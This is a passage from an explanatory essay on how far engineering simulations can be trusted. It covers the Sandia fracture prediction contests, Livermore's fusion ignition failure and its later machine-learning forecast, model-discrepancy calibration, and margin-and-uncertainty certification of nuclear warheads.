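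Ten of the fourteen teams predicted the usual crack path at both speeds, and seven predicted the forces up to and including the peak to within 10% of the measured range. Several made the sheet too stiff from the start, mostly because they represented the loading pins badly, for instance by not letting the sheet rotate around them. One team reported forces around a tenth of the real ones because it counted the load at only one point on the boundary instead of adding up the load at every point. Boyce and colleagues recommend using at least two independent teams where lives depend on the answer.

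The teams could also state how uncertain they were. Of the 84 predicted forces that the organisers compared with measurements, only 17 had a best estimate within the measured range. This was a strict test, since repeated measurements of the peak force differed by only about 2%. But 69 of the predictions came with an uncertainty range, and going by the results table, 39 of those ranges missed the measured range entirely. Six of the 39 came from the team whose loads were added incorrectly. Boyce and colleagues give a failure rate of 77%, but that also counts cases in which the best estimate was right.

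A range can include the measured value and still be too wide to be useful. One team's best estimate for a force was 20,202 newtons, just below the measured 20,230 to 20,650. However, its stated range ran from 10,058 to 24,983, and an engineer who designed for the lower figure would make the part about twice as strong as it needed to be. Most teams had varied only one or two uncertain parameters, because a full analysis takes many runs and they were short of time.

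The third round, in 2016, used a 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities. Kramer and colleagues report that fourteen institutions submitted 21 predictions, all with the correct crack path. In two of them, the curve of load against stretching stayed within the measured bounds, which covered the middle 60% of results from nineteen test pieces. *The third Sandia Fracture Challenge*, a fuller account, reports that entrants generally predicted overall deformation and failure better than in earlier rounds.

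The predictions improved, but each round used a different metal and shape and supplied different data, so some of the improvement may have come from better information. Kramer and colleagues noticed the improvement particularly in teams that had entered before, which suggests that people also learned. The uncertainty estimates improved less clearly. In the third round, measured surface strains tended to vary more than the teams had predicted, and few teams considered the pores and irregular dimensions of printed metal, although the organisers had supplied plenty of data on them. Some teams also misread the questions or made clerical errors.

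### Using a model where nobody has tested it

Contests like these test a model only within its validation domain. Oberkampf and colleagues call validation results "historical statements", records of how accurate a model was on particular problems. The NREL contest shows how much even a small change in the problem can matter. Programs often predicted the force correctly at one point on the blade and wrongly at the next, and a moderate increase in wind speed caused stall.

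Engineers still have to use simulations outside the conditions in which they were tested. Mullins (2016) explains in a Sandia course, *An Introduction to Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification*, that Sandia can do few or no tests of complete weapons because some tests are forbidden, some cost too much or pollute, and there may be too few weapons to spare. Simulations used outside their tested conditions played a part in the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and in a failed prediction of nuclear fusion.

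The best reason to trust an extrapolation is that well-tested physics, such as conservation of energy, governs both the old conditions and the new ones. But a process that was negligible in the tests may dominate elsewhere, and parametrizations may hold only under the conditions they were fitted to. Oberkampf and colleagues give the example of a nuclear reactor accident, in which processes that nobody has tested together may interact. The main uncertainty then comes from lack of knowledge, and repeating the old experiments does little to reduce it.

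Scaling laws allow a small experiment to stand in for a large one, but only for the processes they include. Conduction along the bar depends on time only through the combination αt/L², where L is the bar's length. A bar a tenth as long should therefore go through the same pattern of temperatures in a hundredth of the time, so 36 seconds with a ten-centimetre bar can represent an hour with a one-metre bar. But if the bar is also a tenth as thick, it cools through its sides only ten times as fast. Heat loss then matters a tenth as much relative to conduction in the small experiment, and a serious error in the heat-loss coefficient could go unnoticed.

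Engineers may instead look for a trend in the model's errors. Roy and Oberkampf propose fitting a curve to the errors across the tested conditions, extending it to the new ones, and adding a band for the uncertainty of the fit. This explicitly accounts for the model discrepancy, the gap that remains even with the best parameter values, but it assumes that the errors keep following the trend. If the bar model leaves out radiation, its errors between 60 and 100 degrees might be small and rise slowly. But radiation grows with the fourth power of the absolute temperature, so steel at 600 degrees radiates about 30 times as much as steel at 100, and a straight line through the early errors would miss most of the increase.

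Tuning makes the problem worse because it can hide errors that an engineer could have learned from. Oberkampf and colleagues doubt that a tuned model is even a convincing starting point when the tested and intended conditions do not overlap. They want models that get "the right answers for the right reasons", so they recommend measuring local details as well as totals. They also recommend some experiments just beyond the conditions where the model should work, to find out where it fails. Budgets, safety rules and treaties often prevent those experiments. When Oberkampf and colleagues wrote, there was also no general method for determining how close a new case is to those already tested.

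## A failed prediction and a later success: fusion ignition at Livermore

The failed fusion prediction came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which also designs nuclear warheads and certifies that they will work. Its physicists had been developing fusion codes since 1970 and ran them on some of the world's fastest computers. When the laboratory's giant laser opened in 2009, supporters gave "virtual assurances" that it would achieve ignition, according to AIP's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016). It did not do so until December 2022. The delay mattered for weapons work as well as energy research, because the laser's express purpose was to test the nuclear weapons codes, as Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) explains.

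### What the laser does

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) fires 192 laser beams into a hohlraum, a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The beams heat the inside of the cylinder, which gives off X-rays that strike a tiny round capsule at its centre. The capsule holds a frozen layer of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. As the X-rays burn off the outside of the capsule, the escaping material pushes the rest inwards at hundreds of kilometres per second. This should squeeze the fuel to nearly a hundred times the density of lead and make its centre hot enough for the hydrogen nuclei to fuse.

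Fusion releases neutrons, most of which escape, and helium nuclei, which can heat the surrounding fuel and make more of it fuse. If this self-heating is faster than the cooling, the fuel ignites. The usual test for ignition, set by the US National Academy of Sciences in 1997, is whether the energy from fusion (the yield) exceeds the laser energy that reaches the target. The laser typically delivers about two megajoules per shot, roughly the food energy in a large bar of chocolate. The test doesn't count the far larger amount of electricity needed to run the laser.

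### The campaign of 2010–2012

The National Ignition Campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition. Two months earlier, *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) had summarised the views of ten outside experts for the Department of Energy. The campaign measured its progress with a number calculated from the yield and the compression of the fuel. A value of 1 meant a yield of one megajoule, and 0.3 to 0.5 would have indicated significant self-heating. The best experiments had reached 0.1.

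The codes had predicted that these designs would ignite, or at least heat themselves substantially. Since the laser, targets and instruments had performed very well, the reviewers blamed the simulations. They thought the codes were of limited use even for choosing the next experiments, and called ignition in 2012 "highly unlikely".

One fault concerned the X-ray drive, to which modellers had to apply an ad hoc correction of up to 60%, varying during the shot, to match the measured implosions. Better data on how the shell material behaves under pressure had cut the correction to about 20% just before the review, but Crandall still called this a substantial anomaly.

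The other fault was the designers' assumption that the X-rays could burn the shell down to 0.28 milligrams before much of its material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. In the experiments, the yield fell sharply once less than 0.40 milligrams remained and the implosion speed passed 300 kilometres per second, short of the goal of 370.

In *Detailed implosion modeling of deuterium-tritium layered experiments on the National Ignition Facility*, Clark, Hinkel and colleagues (2012) re-simulated several shots after the experiments, using the measured roughness of the capsules. Their two-dimensional simulations matched most measurements, but the real yields were typically five to ten times lower than the simulated ones.

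The matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team had adjusted the X-ray drive until the simulation reproduced the speed of the shock waves, the path of the shell, the moment of peak neutron output and the compression of the fuel. Clark and colleagues warned that the adjusted drive was not an accurate picture of the X-rays in the hohlraum. It compensated for whatever physics the codes were missing, and other drives could also fit reasonably well. The team had also tuned the drive with one-dimensional simulations, in which the capsule stays perfectly round, because tuning in two dimensions took too much computing. Yet the low yields suggested that the real capsules were badly distorted. The calibration may therefore have hidden some of the error, and someone who judged the model by the shell's path would have missed a large error in the yield, the quantity of interest.

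### What had gone wrong

*New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) describes three main causes that later experiments pointed to. The X-rays struck the capsule more unevenly than expected, more shell material sometimes got into the fuel, and the tent, a thin plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, disturbed the implosion.

Physicists had worried about the tent for years. *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025), an article in the laboratory's own magazine, *Science & Technology Review*, explains that in 2007 the computers were too small to simulate the tent in enough detail. In their 2012 simulations, Clark and colleagues represented the tent by making the shell slightly thicker where the two touched. Finer simulations had suggested that this was adequate and that the tent hardly affected the final shape.

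Clark and others later calculated how much each flaw mattered in a shot from March 2012. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce the results:

| Simulation of the March 2012 shot | Neutrons produced | Ratio to measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect capsule, even X-rays | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 79 |
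| Uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 9 |
| Tent only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 |
| All flaws, two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 |
| All flaws, three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 |
| Measured | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |

The tent alone cut the simulated yield fifteenfold. Simulating in three dimensions was not enough, since Osolin reports that earlier three-dimensional simulations without these effects had also predicted far too high a yield.

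Designers changed how the tent held the capsule, and according to Science & Technology Review the measured performance improved as the simulations had predicted. This is somewhat better evidence than the close match at the bottom of the table, which was not a blind prediction.

The codes could explain old shots but still could not reliably predict new ones. In May 2016 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US warheads, concluded that the codes were "not capturing the necessary physics to make such predictions with confidence". It blamed the campaign's failure on poor management and a failure to appreciate this limitation. It also said it was unclear whether NIF could achieve ignition at all.

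Meanwhile, the designers were making the implosions less sensitive to flaws. They reshaped the laser pulse to keep the shell more stable, and the first clear self-heating followed in 2013. They replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, which allowed a shorter pulse and better symmetry. They then enlarged the capsule relative to the hohlraum so that it absorbed more of the energy. In August 2021, a shot with 1.9 megajoules of laser energy yielded 1.35 megajoules. Repeat shots showed that the design was extremely sensitive to small flaws.

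Specialists still disagreed about how much laser energy ignition required. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) reported an early prediction of about 1 megajoule and current estimates of roughly 5 to 10. Five months later, on 5 December 2022, NIF achieved ignition, using 2.05 megajoules of laser energy to produce 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The laboratory had raised the laser's energy slightly, which allowed it to use a thicker shell that tolerated more defects.

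### How the forecast worked

This time a team at the laboratory had calculated the chance of success in advance. Nobody knows before a shot exactly how evenly the X-rays will strike the capsule or how much shell material will mix into the fuel. The team therefore estimated how much these flaws had varied in earlier shots and assumed they would vary similarly in the next one.

They began with about 30,000 simulations of the 2021 design, varying eight inputs that represent such flaws. *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations* dates this work to October 2022. The next step needed about a million simulations, far too many to run, so they trained a neural network, called a surrogate model, to imitate the simulation quickly. They used it to search for combinations of flaws that would explain the measurements from the August 2021 shot and its three repeats, which produced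 a probability distribution for the flaws.

For the new design, the forecasters ran a few dozen more simulations and used them to adjust the neural network. They then drew flaws at random from the distribution and used the network to calculate the yield for each. The 
share of yields above 2.05 megajoules was the probability of ignition. The neural network made the calculation fast, but the physics still came from HYDRA, the simulation code the laboratory had also used in the failed campaign. The forecasters added information from real shots about what tends to go wrong.

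### When 50% became 74%

The team finished its analysis in late November 2022 and showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. The team estimated that the new design had a 50.2% chance of ignition and the 2021 design 17.3%. A year later, Kustowski and colleagues gave the figures as 48% and 7%. The team may have revised the model in between.

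The abstract of *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives a higher probability, "greater than 70%", and describes the prediction as made before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports the exact figure as 74%. But Kelli Humbird, a co-author, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50% to 70%.

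So the forecast before the shot was about 50%. The 74% figure almost certainly came after the shot, and probably after November 2023, when the team was still presenting 48%. The changes may well have improved the model, but the 74% should not count as a blind prediction.

### What one success can show

A failed shot would not have contradicted a 50% forecast either, so one success is little evidence that the probability was right. It is better evidence that the new design improved on the old one. Success was about seven times as likely if the chance was 48% as if it was still the old design's 7%, or about three times as likely using the laboratory's first pair of figures. But it was only about one and a half times as likely at 74% as at 48%, which is far too small a difference to choose between those two estimates. Twenty similar shots would begin to separate them, with about fifteen successes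 expected at 74% and ten at 48%, but NIF fires only about ten full-scale fusion shots a year, and the designs keep changing.

The predicted yields provide stronger evidence. Brian Spears, who led the forecasting work, recalled that the measured yield was near the upper end of the model's 50% probability range. The designers' own HYDRA simulations had predicted more than two and a half times the yield of the previous shot, and Science & Technology Review reports that the result fell within the designers' predicted range. Ten years earlier, simulated yields had been five to ten times too high.

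However, this was a much easier prediction. The new shot used a modified capsule and 8% more laser energy than the 2021 design, and the forecasters had measurements from four closely related shots. In 2010 the modellers were predicting how fuel would behave under conditions no laboratory had produced. The 2022 success is good evidence that the method works for small changes to a tested design, but it doesn't show that the codes could have made the original prediction correctly.

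Humbird said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model", and the team then forecast more shots. In their slides, Kustowski and colleagues plotted later shots with the 2.05-megajoule design beside the forecast and judged the forecast validated. In the abstract for the same talk, they wrote more cautiously that the later shots "begin to form a validation set". The slides also gave chances of ignition between 74% and 93% for three designs that nobody had yet fired. For the riskiest of these, the middle half of the predicted yields ran from 1.9 to 8.6 megajoules, so a wide range of results would have looked like a success for the model.

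The published list of ignition shots is not enough to judge the forecasts, because it omits failed attempts, which a fair score of the probabilities must include. *Igniting the future*, from the Institute of Plasma Physics and Laser Microfusion, lists seven shots after December 2022, up to April 2025, with yields from 2.4 to 8.6 megajoules. Yields also still vary widely. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) describes two shots in early 2025 that used the same new type of capsule and the same laser energy, but one yielded 5.0 megajoules and the other 8.6.

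The forecasters Humbird, Gaffney and colleagues wrote in *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments* that truly predictive models remain a challenge. Modellers can often explain a shot well after tuning a simulation's uncertain inputs to match it, but a forecaster has to know those inputs beforehand. The team had begun to test whether a model based on 1.9-megajoule shots could predict shots at 2.2 megajoules.

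NIF's managers now plan to raise the laser's energy to 2.6 megajoules by 2032, and Brunton expects yields above 30 megajoules, more than three times the record. This prediction again goes well beyond the tested range. Kustowski and colleagues had suggested that performance might level off after an upgrade.

### What the failure meant for warheads

In 2012 Christopher Deeney, who helped run the warhead programme, admitted that if the fusion codes had been accurate, he would have been announcing ignition. He told Physics Today that their inaccuracy raised no concern about the warheads, because the weapons codes could be checked against the many past nuclear tests. The fusion codes had no comparable record of laboratory ignition.

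Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, was harsher. In 1995 he had predicted that instabilities and magnetic fields would prevent a symmetrical implosion at NIF. In 2016 he told AIP that the government's review had vindicated him. He also argued that the temperatures, pressures and densities at NIF differ fundamentally from those in a warhead, and that applying NIF's results to weapons would be "outrageously irresponsible".

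Bodner was right that ignition would be difficult, but NIF has since achieved it with the approach he rejected. If, as he objected, conditions at NIF are too different from those in a warhead for its successes to support the weapons codes, then its failures are not strong evidence against them either.

Crandall, who had summarised the 2012 review and helped oversee NIF, thought the failure had been useful. He told AIP that it had made weapons scientists more cautious about extrapolating from the old nuclear tests, and he considered this extremely important. Even a defender of the programme accepted that the codes could give misleading results outside the range of the tests.

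NIF also has uses that do not require predicting its yield. Brunton reports that the laboratory used an ignition shot to help certify that a new warhead, the W87-1, can survive hostile conditions. In such a test the shot serves mainly as a source of intense radiation, which the experimenters can measure. Deeney's defence of the weapons codes is harder to assess, because it depends on how closely the warheads now in service still resemble those exploded in tests, the last of which took place in 1992.

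## Estimating how wrong a simulation could be

The Livermore forecasters calculated a probability of ignition instead of a single yield because they didn't know which flaws the next capsule would have. Engineers use the same approach for many other simulations. They list everything that could make a result wrong, describe how large each error might be, and work out their combined effect on the quantity of interest.

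### Turning one number into a range

Roy and Oberkampf work through the procedure for a wind tunnel that accelerates air to eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it expands, and below 80 kelvin (about −193 °C) it can condense and damage the test object. The aim is 95% confidence that the air will stay at or above 80 K. A single run of the simulation gives 85.3 K, which looks safe.

Two inputs are uncertain. The first is the temperature of the air before it expands, which varies between runs of the tunnel. Extensive measurements show a bell curve centred on 1,200 K with a standard deviation of 40 K. The second is the tunnel's effective radius, which is uncertain because nobody knows how much of the layer of slow air along the walls is turbulent. Separate simulations put the radius at 14 centimetres if the layer is smooth throughout and 13 if it is turbulent throughout. Roy and Oberkampf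 therefore use the interval from 13 to 14, without assuming that any value in it is more likely than another.

They then pick ten radii from the interval and, for each one, draw 100 starting temperatures at random from the bell curve, for 1,000 runs in total. The runs for each radius produce a curve that gives the probability of the result falling below any chosen temperature. The region between the outermost curves is a *probability box*. At 80 K, the box gives a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single figure.

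Two further errors widen the box. Runs on grids of 128, 256 and 512 cells give 85.31, 85.82 and 85.95 K, so Richardson extrapolation with a safety factor of 1.25 puts the numerical error on the coarsest grid at up to 0.86 K. To estimate the error of the model itself, Roy and Oberkampf compare simulated and measured temperatures at three lower pressures and find gaps of 2.8 to 3.1 K. Extending that trend to the tunnel's working pressure gives a model error of up to 3.27 K. With both errors included, the chance that the temperature falls below 80 K could be as high as 25%, so the tunnel fails the requirement.

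The measurements in this example are invented, so it illustrates the method without testing it. The extrapolation also looks optimistic. The three gaps shrink as the pressure rises, so the fitted line predicts a gap of only 2.3 K at the working pressure, which is smaller than all three. The wall layer was smooth in all three tests but may be turbulent at the working pressure, yet even the upper limit is barely above the largest of the three gaps.

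This simulation is simple enough to run a thousand times. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan writes in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016) that others take anywhere from minutes to months per run. Roy and Oberkampf say that an analysis may need hundreds of thousands of runs. Studying rare failures takes the most runs, because a one-in-a-thousand event turns up only about ten times in 10,000 runs.

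Modellers therefore often replace the simulation with a surrogate. Livermore used a neural network, but many statisticians prefer a *Gaussian process*. It fits a smooth curve through the results of existing runs, with an error band that is narrow near those runs and wider between them, so the modeller can see where another run would help most. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) notes that the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points. Ten times the data thus takes a thousand times the computation. A surrogate also adds its own errors to any it copies from the simulation. O'Hagan complains that applied mathematicians tend to leave both the surrogate's error and the model's out of the total.

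### Chance and lack of knowledge

Specialists call the variation in the tunnel's starting temperature *aleatory* uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, and the doubt about its radius *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More measurements can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. Which kind applies can depend on the question. The length of a part that a production line will make next week is a matter of chance, but a part already on the bench has a fixed length, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic until someone measures it.

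Mixing up the two can make a product look much safer than it is. Suppose a bracket has to carry 95 kilonewtons. The breaking loads of individual brackets vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 kilonewtons. The supplier has just changed the alloy, and engineers know only that the new average breaking load is between 98 and 108 kilonewtons. The share of brackets that will break below 95 kilonewtons could therefore be anywhere from almost zero, if the average is 108, to 6.7%, if it is 98.

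An analyst might instead treat every average from 98 to 108 as equally likely and draw a new one at random for each simulated bracket, which gives a failure rate of 0.6%. But the real average is the same for every bracket, and if it is 98, about one in fifteen brackets in every batch will fail.

The problem gets worse with more unknowns, because independent random draws rarely all err in the same direction. If four corrections could each be off by up to 1, the total could be off by 4, but random draws would put it beyond 3 only about once in 200 tries.

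Bayesian statisticians such as O'Hagan do use probabilities for both kinds of uncertainty. To a Bayesian, 0.6% expresses how strongly the analyst believes that a particular bracket will break, and it may be a sensible basis for a bet. But a manager could mistake it for a failure rate. *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006), a Sandia paper on decisions about nuclear weapons, recommends quantifying the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The manager can then see that the wide range comes mostly from ignorance of the new alloy, and that testing a few brackets would narrow it.

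### When the model itself is wrong

Varying a model's inputs can't reveal an error in its equations. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed giving that error a term of its own. In its usual form, which leaves out a scale factor from the original, the equation is

z(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

For the heated bar, z is a thermometer reading at position x, and η is the model's result there, calculated with the best value of its uncertain parameter θ, the heat-loss coefficient. The model discrepancy δ is the error that remains in the model's result even with that value, perhaps because the model ignores radiation. The thermometer's random error is ε. Averaging many readings at the same position reduces ε but doesn't change δ.

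The usual practice is to leave out δ and tune θ until the model fits. O'Hagan explains what goes wrong with an example that he and Jenný Brynjarsdóttir studied in 2014, the "simple machine". The machine turns effort x into work. In theory the work is βx, and the true β is 0.65. In reality friction and other losses grow with effort, so the machine produces

0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 2 it delivers 1.18 units of work instead of 1.30, and at 4 it delivers 2.17 instead of 2.60. A modeller who doesn't know about the losses fits a straight line to noisy measurements between 0.1 and 4:

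| Measurements | Estimate of β | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.504 to 0.620 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.536 to 0.604 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.547 to 0.595 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.565 exactly |

None of the ranges contains 0.65. More measurements average out the noise and narrow the range around the slope of the best straight line through a curve. That slope also depends on where the modeller measures. With unlimited data between 2 and 6, the estimate is 0.529.

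A slightly wrong formula can also distort predictions. In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. Its true peak temperature is 12.2. A modeller who fits a slightly wrong formula to 91 measurements taken before the peak predicts a peak of 19.4, with a standard error of 1.6. With 91 measurements that extend past the peak, the prediction improves to 11.85, but the standard error falls to 0.08, so the true value is still about four standard errors away.

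### What the discrepancy term repairs

Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled δ as another Gaussian process. This assumes that the model's error varies smoothly with x and is as likely to be positive as negative. They tried the method on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Siberia, and others have since used it for spot welding, hydrology and climate prediction.

For the simple machine, adding the discrepancy term makes the range for β much wider, and the range no longer closes in on a wrong value as the data increase. O'Hagan reports that the estimate still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions between the measured points do improve. At an effort of 1.5, the straight line gives 0.85 but the machine delivers 0.91, and fitting the discrepancy term to nearby measurements can correct for that gap.

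The data can't determine β because they only determine the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy. At an effort of 2, a β of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12 gives 1.18, and so does a β of 0.50 with a discrepancy of +0.18. For any β, some δ fits the real machine perfectly. Statisticians call such a parameter *unidentifiable*.

Far outside the range of the measurements, the estimated discrepancy drifts back towards zero and the prediction becomes a straight line again. At an effort of 20, the machine delivers 6.5 units of work, but the predicted line, with a slope of 0.565, gives 11.3. Using the true β of 0.65 would make the prediction worse, at 13. To extrapolate, the modeller has to know how the losses grow.

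An engineer might know some of this in advance, for example that the machine loses nothing at zero effort and increasingly more as the effort rises. O'Hagan builds these facts into the Gaussian process and expects a better estimate of β. But he says that extrapolation also requires good knowledge of δ beyond the data, which he calls "seriously challenging".

An example in Li and Xiong (2022), *Physical Parameter Calibration*, shows how much the answer depends on what the user knows about the model's error. Someone throws a ball downwards and tracks it for a second to estimate the strength of gravity, set at 10 metres per second squared in the example. A model that ignores air resistance fits best with a value of 7.41. Li and Xiong's method requires an assumption about the model's average error. Assuming that it is zero over the whole second gives 7.76. Assuming that it is zero over the first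 half-second, when the ball is slow and the air matters less, gives 8.94. Only an average error of 0.374 metres gives 10, and nobody would know that figure without already knowing the strength of gravity.

*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) presents a later method that does much better in one artificial test. It estimates a parameter whose true value is 2.5 with a typical error of about 0.01, compared with about 0.5 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach. Its predictions also stay closer to the truth outside the measured range than those of a simple best fit. But the method again assumes by default that the model's average error is zero, which is exactly right in this test. The paper also reports accurate predictions in one real application, the behavior of mirrors for chip-making machines at temperatures far above those used for fitting. The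 method would still go wrong wherever its assumption about the average error was wrong.

### How often error bars miss

Physicists have measured some constants repeatedly for more than a century, so their old error bars can be checked against better values. Henrion and Fischhoff did this in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) and found that the better values fell outside the stated errors much more often than they should have. In 1941, for example, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so the 1941 value was off by four times its stated error. Random scatter is unlikely to explain a miss that large. An unnoticed systematic error would shift the result without increasing the scatter, much as the losses do in the simple machine.

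Fewer people have checked the error bars of simulations than those of measurements. The best evidence comes from the second Sandia contest to predict how metal tears, in which more than half of the stated ranges missed the measurements entirely. Most teams had skipped much of the first step, which is to list what could be wrong, so a careful analysis of a weapon or a reactor may do better. The range in Livermore's 2022 forecast did contain the result, but that forecast was for a small change to a tested design. People who simulate reactor accidents may never be able to check and correct their ranges, as weather forecasters can every day.

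### Errors that nobody has listed

A more basic objection is that an analyst can't assign a distribution to an error that nobody has thought of. Roy and Oberkampf concede that some errors are hard to identify, such as a wrong assumption about how people will misuse a system, or about how a complete system will behave when only its parts have been tested. Pilch and colleagues expect "unknown unknowns" to remain in any complex problem. Analysts may also know about an error but misjudge its size, as happened with the tent around Livermore's fuel capsule.

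The oldest way engineers allow for error is to multiply the calculated error or the required strength by a safety factor. This can cover errors that nobody has identified, but only if they are about as large as those in the cases the factor came from. The factor of 1.25 for grid errors, for instance, does not cover missing physics. For the simple machine at an effort of 20, the designer would need a factor of at least 1.7.

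Intervals don't require us to assume that every value has a known probability. Someone still has to choose the endpoints, and the true value can lie outside them. The radius might not be between 13 and 14 centimetres, for example, if the tunnel's wall layer did something that neither of the separate simulations included. Very wide intervals are more likely to contain the true value, but they may be too wide to be useful, as one team in the Sandia contest showed.

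Bayesians can instead widen their distributions, and the discrepancy term lets them do so systematically. O'Hagan warns that far from the data the resulting ranges are wide and "may still not be wide enough". Records of past errors would help analysts judge how much to widen them, but such records are scarcest for systems that nobody can test.

Pilch and colleagues accept that no calculation will close this gap. They argue that officials should treat the computed uncertainty as one input to a decision and say openly where they are relying on judgment. Sandia traditionally handled the problem by making conservative assumptions at every stage, so engineers often asserted that a weapon had margin to spare without knowing how much. Its newer approach compares the calculated margin with the calculated uncertainty, so an error missing from the list makes the comparison look better than it should.

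## Certifying nuclear warheads without explosive tests

Sandia and the other US weapons laboratories compare margins with uncertainties because they can no longer explode a warhead to see whether it works. The United States carried out about 1,000 nuclear tests before it began a moratorium in 1992. Its warheads have since aged well beyond the roughly 20 years their designers generally planned for, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report from the congressional auditors. The laboratories' directors must still tell the president every year whether the warheads will work.

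### What the tests provided

Before the moratorium, designers who predicted a warhead's yield, the energy it releases, could soon check their prediction against an actual explosion. But hardly any information escapes from inside an exploding warhead, as Miller, a former director of the Livermore laboratory who was responsible for more than a dozen tests, explains in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025). Experimenters could work out the yield and a few other overall quantities, but rarely why the device had behaved as it did.

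Designers filled the gap with simulations, which were poor by today's standards. In *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006) describe codes full of ad hoc multipliers that designers adjusted to match the measurements. The two led weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories that design the nuclear part of US warheads. They say the old codes worked best for small steps between already tested designs. Miller adds that two tests within one family of designs often needed different adjustments.

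So the tests made up for weak simulations. They also trained designers, who found out quickly when a prediction failed. Designers who started after 1992 have not had that experience.

GAO reports that it may be impossible to build exact copies of the old warheads, which might otherwise avoid the problem. Workers made each original essentially by hand, and the factories have dismantled some of the production lines.

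### What replaced them

In 1993 the government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to provide evidence that does not depend on explosive tests. Inspectors examine parts from stored warheads for cracks, corrosion and other signs of age. Sandia is responsible for the non-nuclear components, such as those that arm and fire the warhead, and can test many of them directly. Its staff told GAO that they could not afford enough tests to rely on statistics alone, and that they could not reproduce the conditions of a nuclear explosion.

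The nuclear part is harder to study. Researchers run subcritical experiments, in which plutonium never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction, and use lasers such as NIF to study other materials at extreme temperatures and pressures. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by nuclear-news, describes a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque. The plant's developers say that by the end of the decade it will subject weapon parts to the kinds of stress they would meet in a nuclear blast.

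Simulations connect these separate measurements to the performance of a whole warhead, and the laboratories check the simulations against records of old nuclear tests. They do not accept a code that fits the laboratory experiments but does not reproduce the old test of the same device.

Every year, the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons, each send the president an independent assessment. They must say whether a nuclear test is needed to settle any doubt. According to Miller, a director reaches an answer after the team responsible for a warhead, a team from the rival laboratory and an internal *red team* each present an evaluation. Goodwin and Juzaitis define a red team as a separate group that may question any part of the designers' work and do its own calculations. The commander takes advice from a different panel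 of experts.

The assessments have so far concluded that no test is necessary. Miller says they are the judgment of experienced people who have looked at all the evidence, and that they have never been a proof, even when the country was testing.

### Margin divided by uncertainty

An outsider can't easily examine that kind of judgment, and in the 1990s the laboratories had no common way of presenting it. In 2001 Livermore and Los Alamos began to develop one, called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, or QMU.

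Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) explain the idea with a petrol engine in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, written for JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. The spark in a cylinder needs a certain minimum energy to ignite the fuel. Well above that threshold, a stronger spark makes almost no difference. Near it, a small change in the spark, the temperature or the fuel mixture can decide whether the fuel ignites. Eardley and colleagues call this steep region a cliff. They call ignition a *gate*, because what happens next depends only on whether the engine got through it.

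A warhead also has to pass through a series of gates. Experts list these gates and the credible ways the weapon could fail, and they estimate a threshold and an expected performance for each.

Take an invented gate at which some quantity must reach at least 100 units. Simulations and experiments put the warhead's value at 130, so the margin is

M = 130 − 100 = 30

The real value might be lower than 130, and the real threshold might be higher than 100. Suppose that these doubts together come to an uncertainty U of 12. The ratio is then

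M/U = 30/12 = 2.5

Goodwin and Juzaitis call this the confidence ratio and require it to be well above 1 at every gate.

Now an inspector finds that a part has aged in a way nobody has studied, which adds a further uncertainty of 20. If the two uncertainties are independent, the analyst can combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

U = √(12² + 20²) ≈ 23.3, so M/U ≈ 1.3

The best estimate of the warhead's performance is still 130, but there is much less reason to rely on it. The managers can now compare ways to raise the ratio. Experiments that cut the new uncertainty from 20 to 5 would raise it to 2.3, while halving the original uncertainty of 12 would raise it only to 1.4. The managers could also change the design so that the warhead performs further above the threshold.

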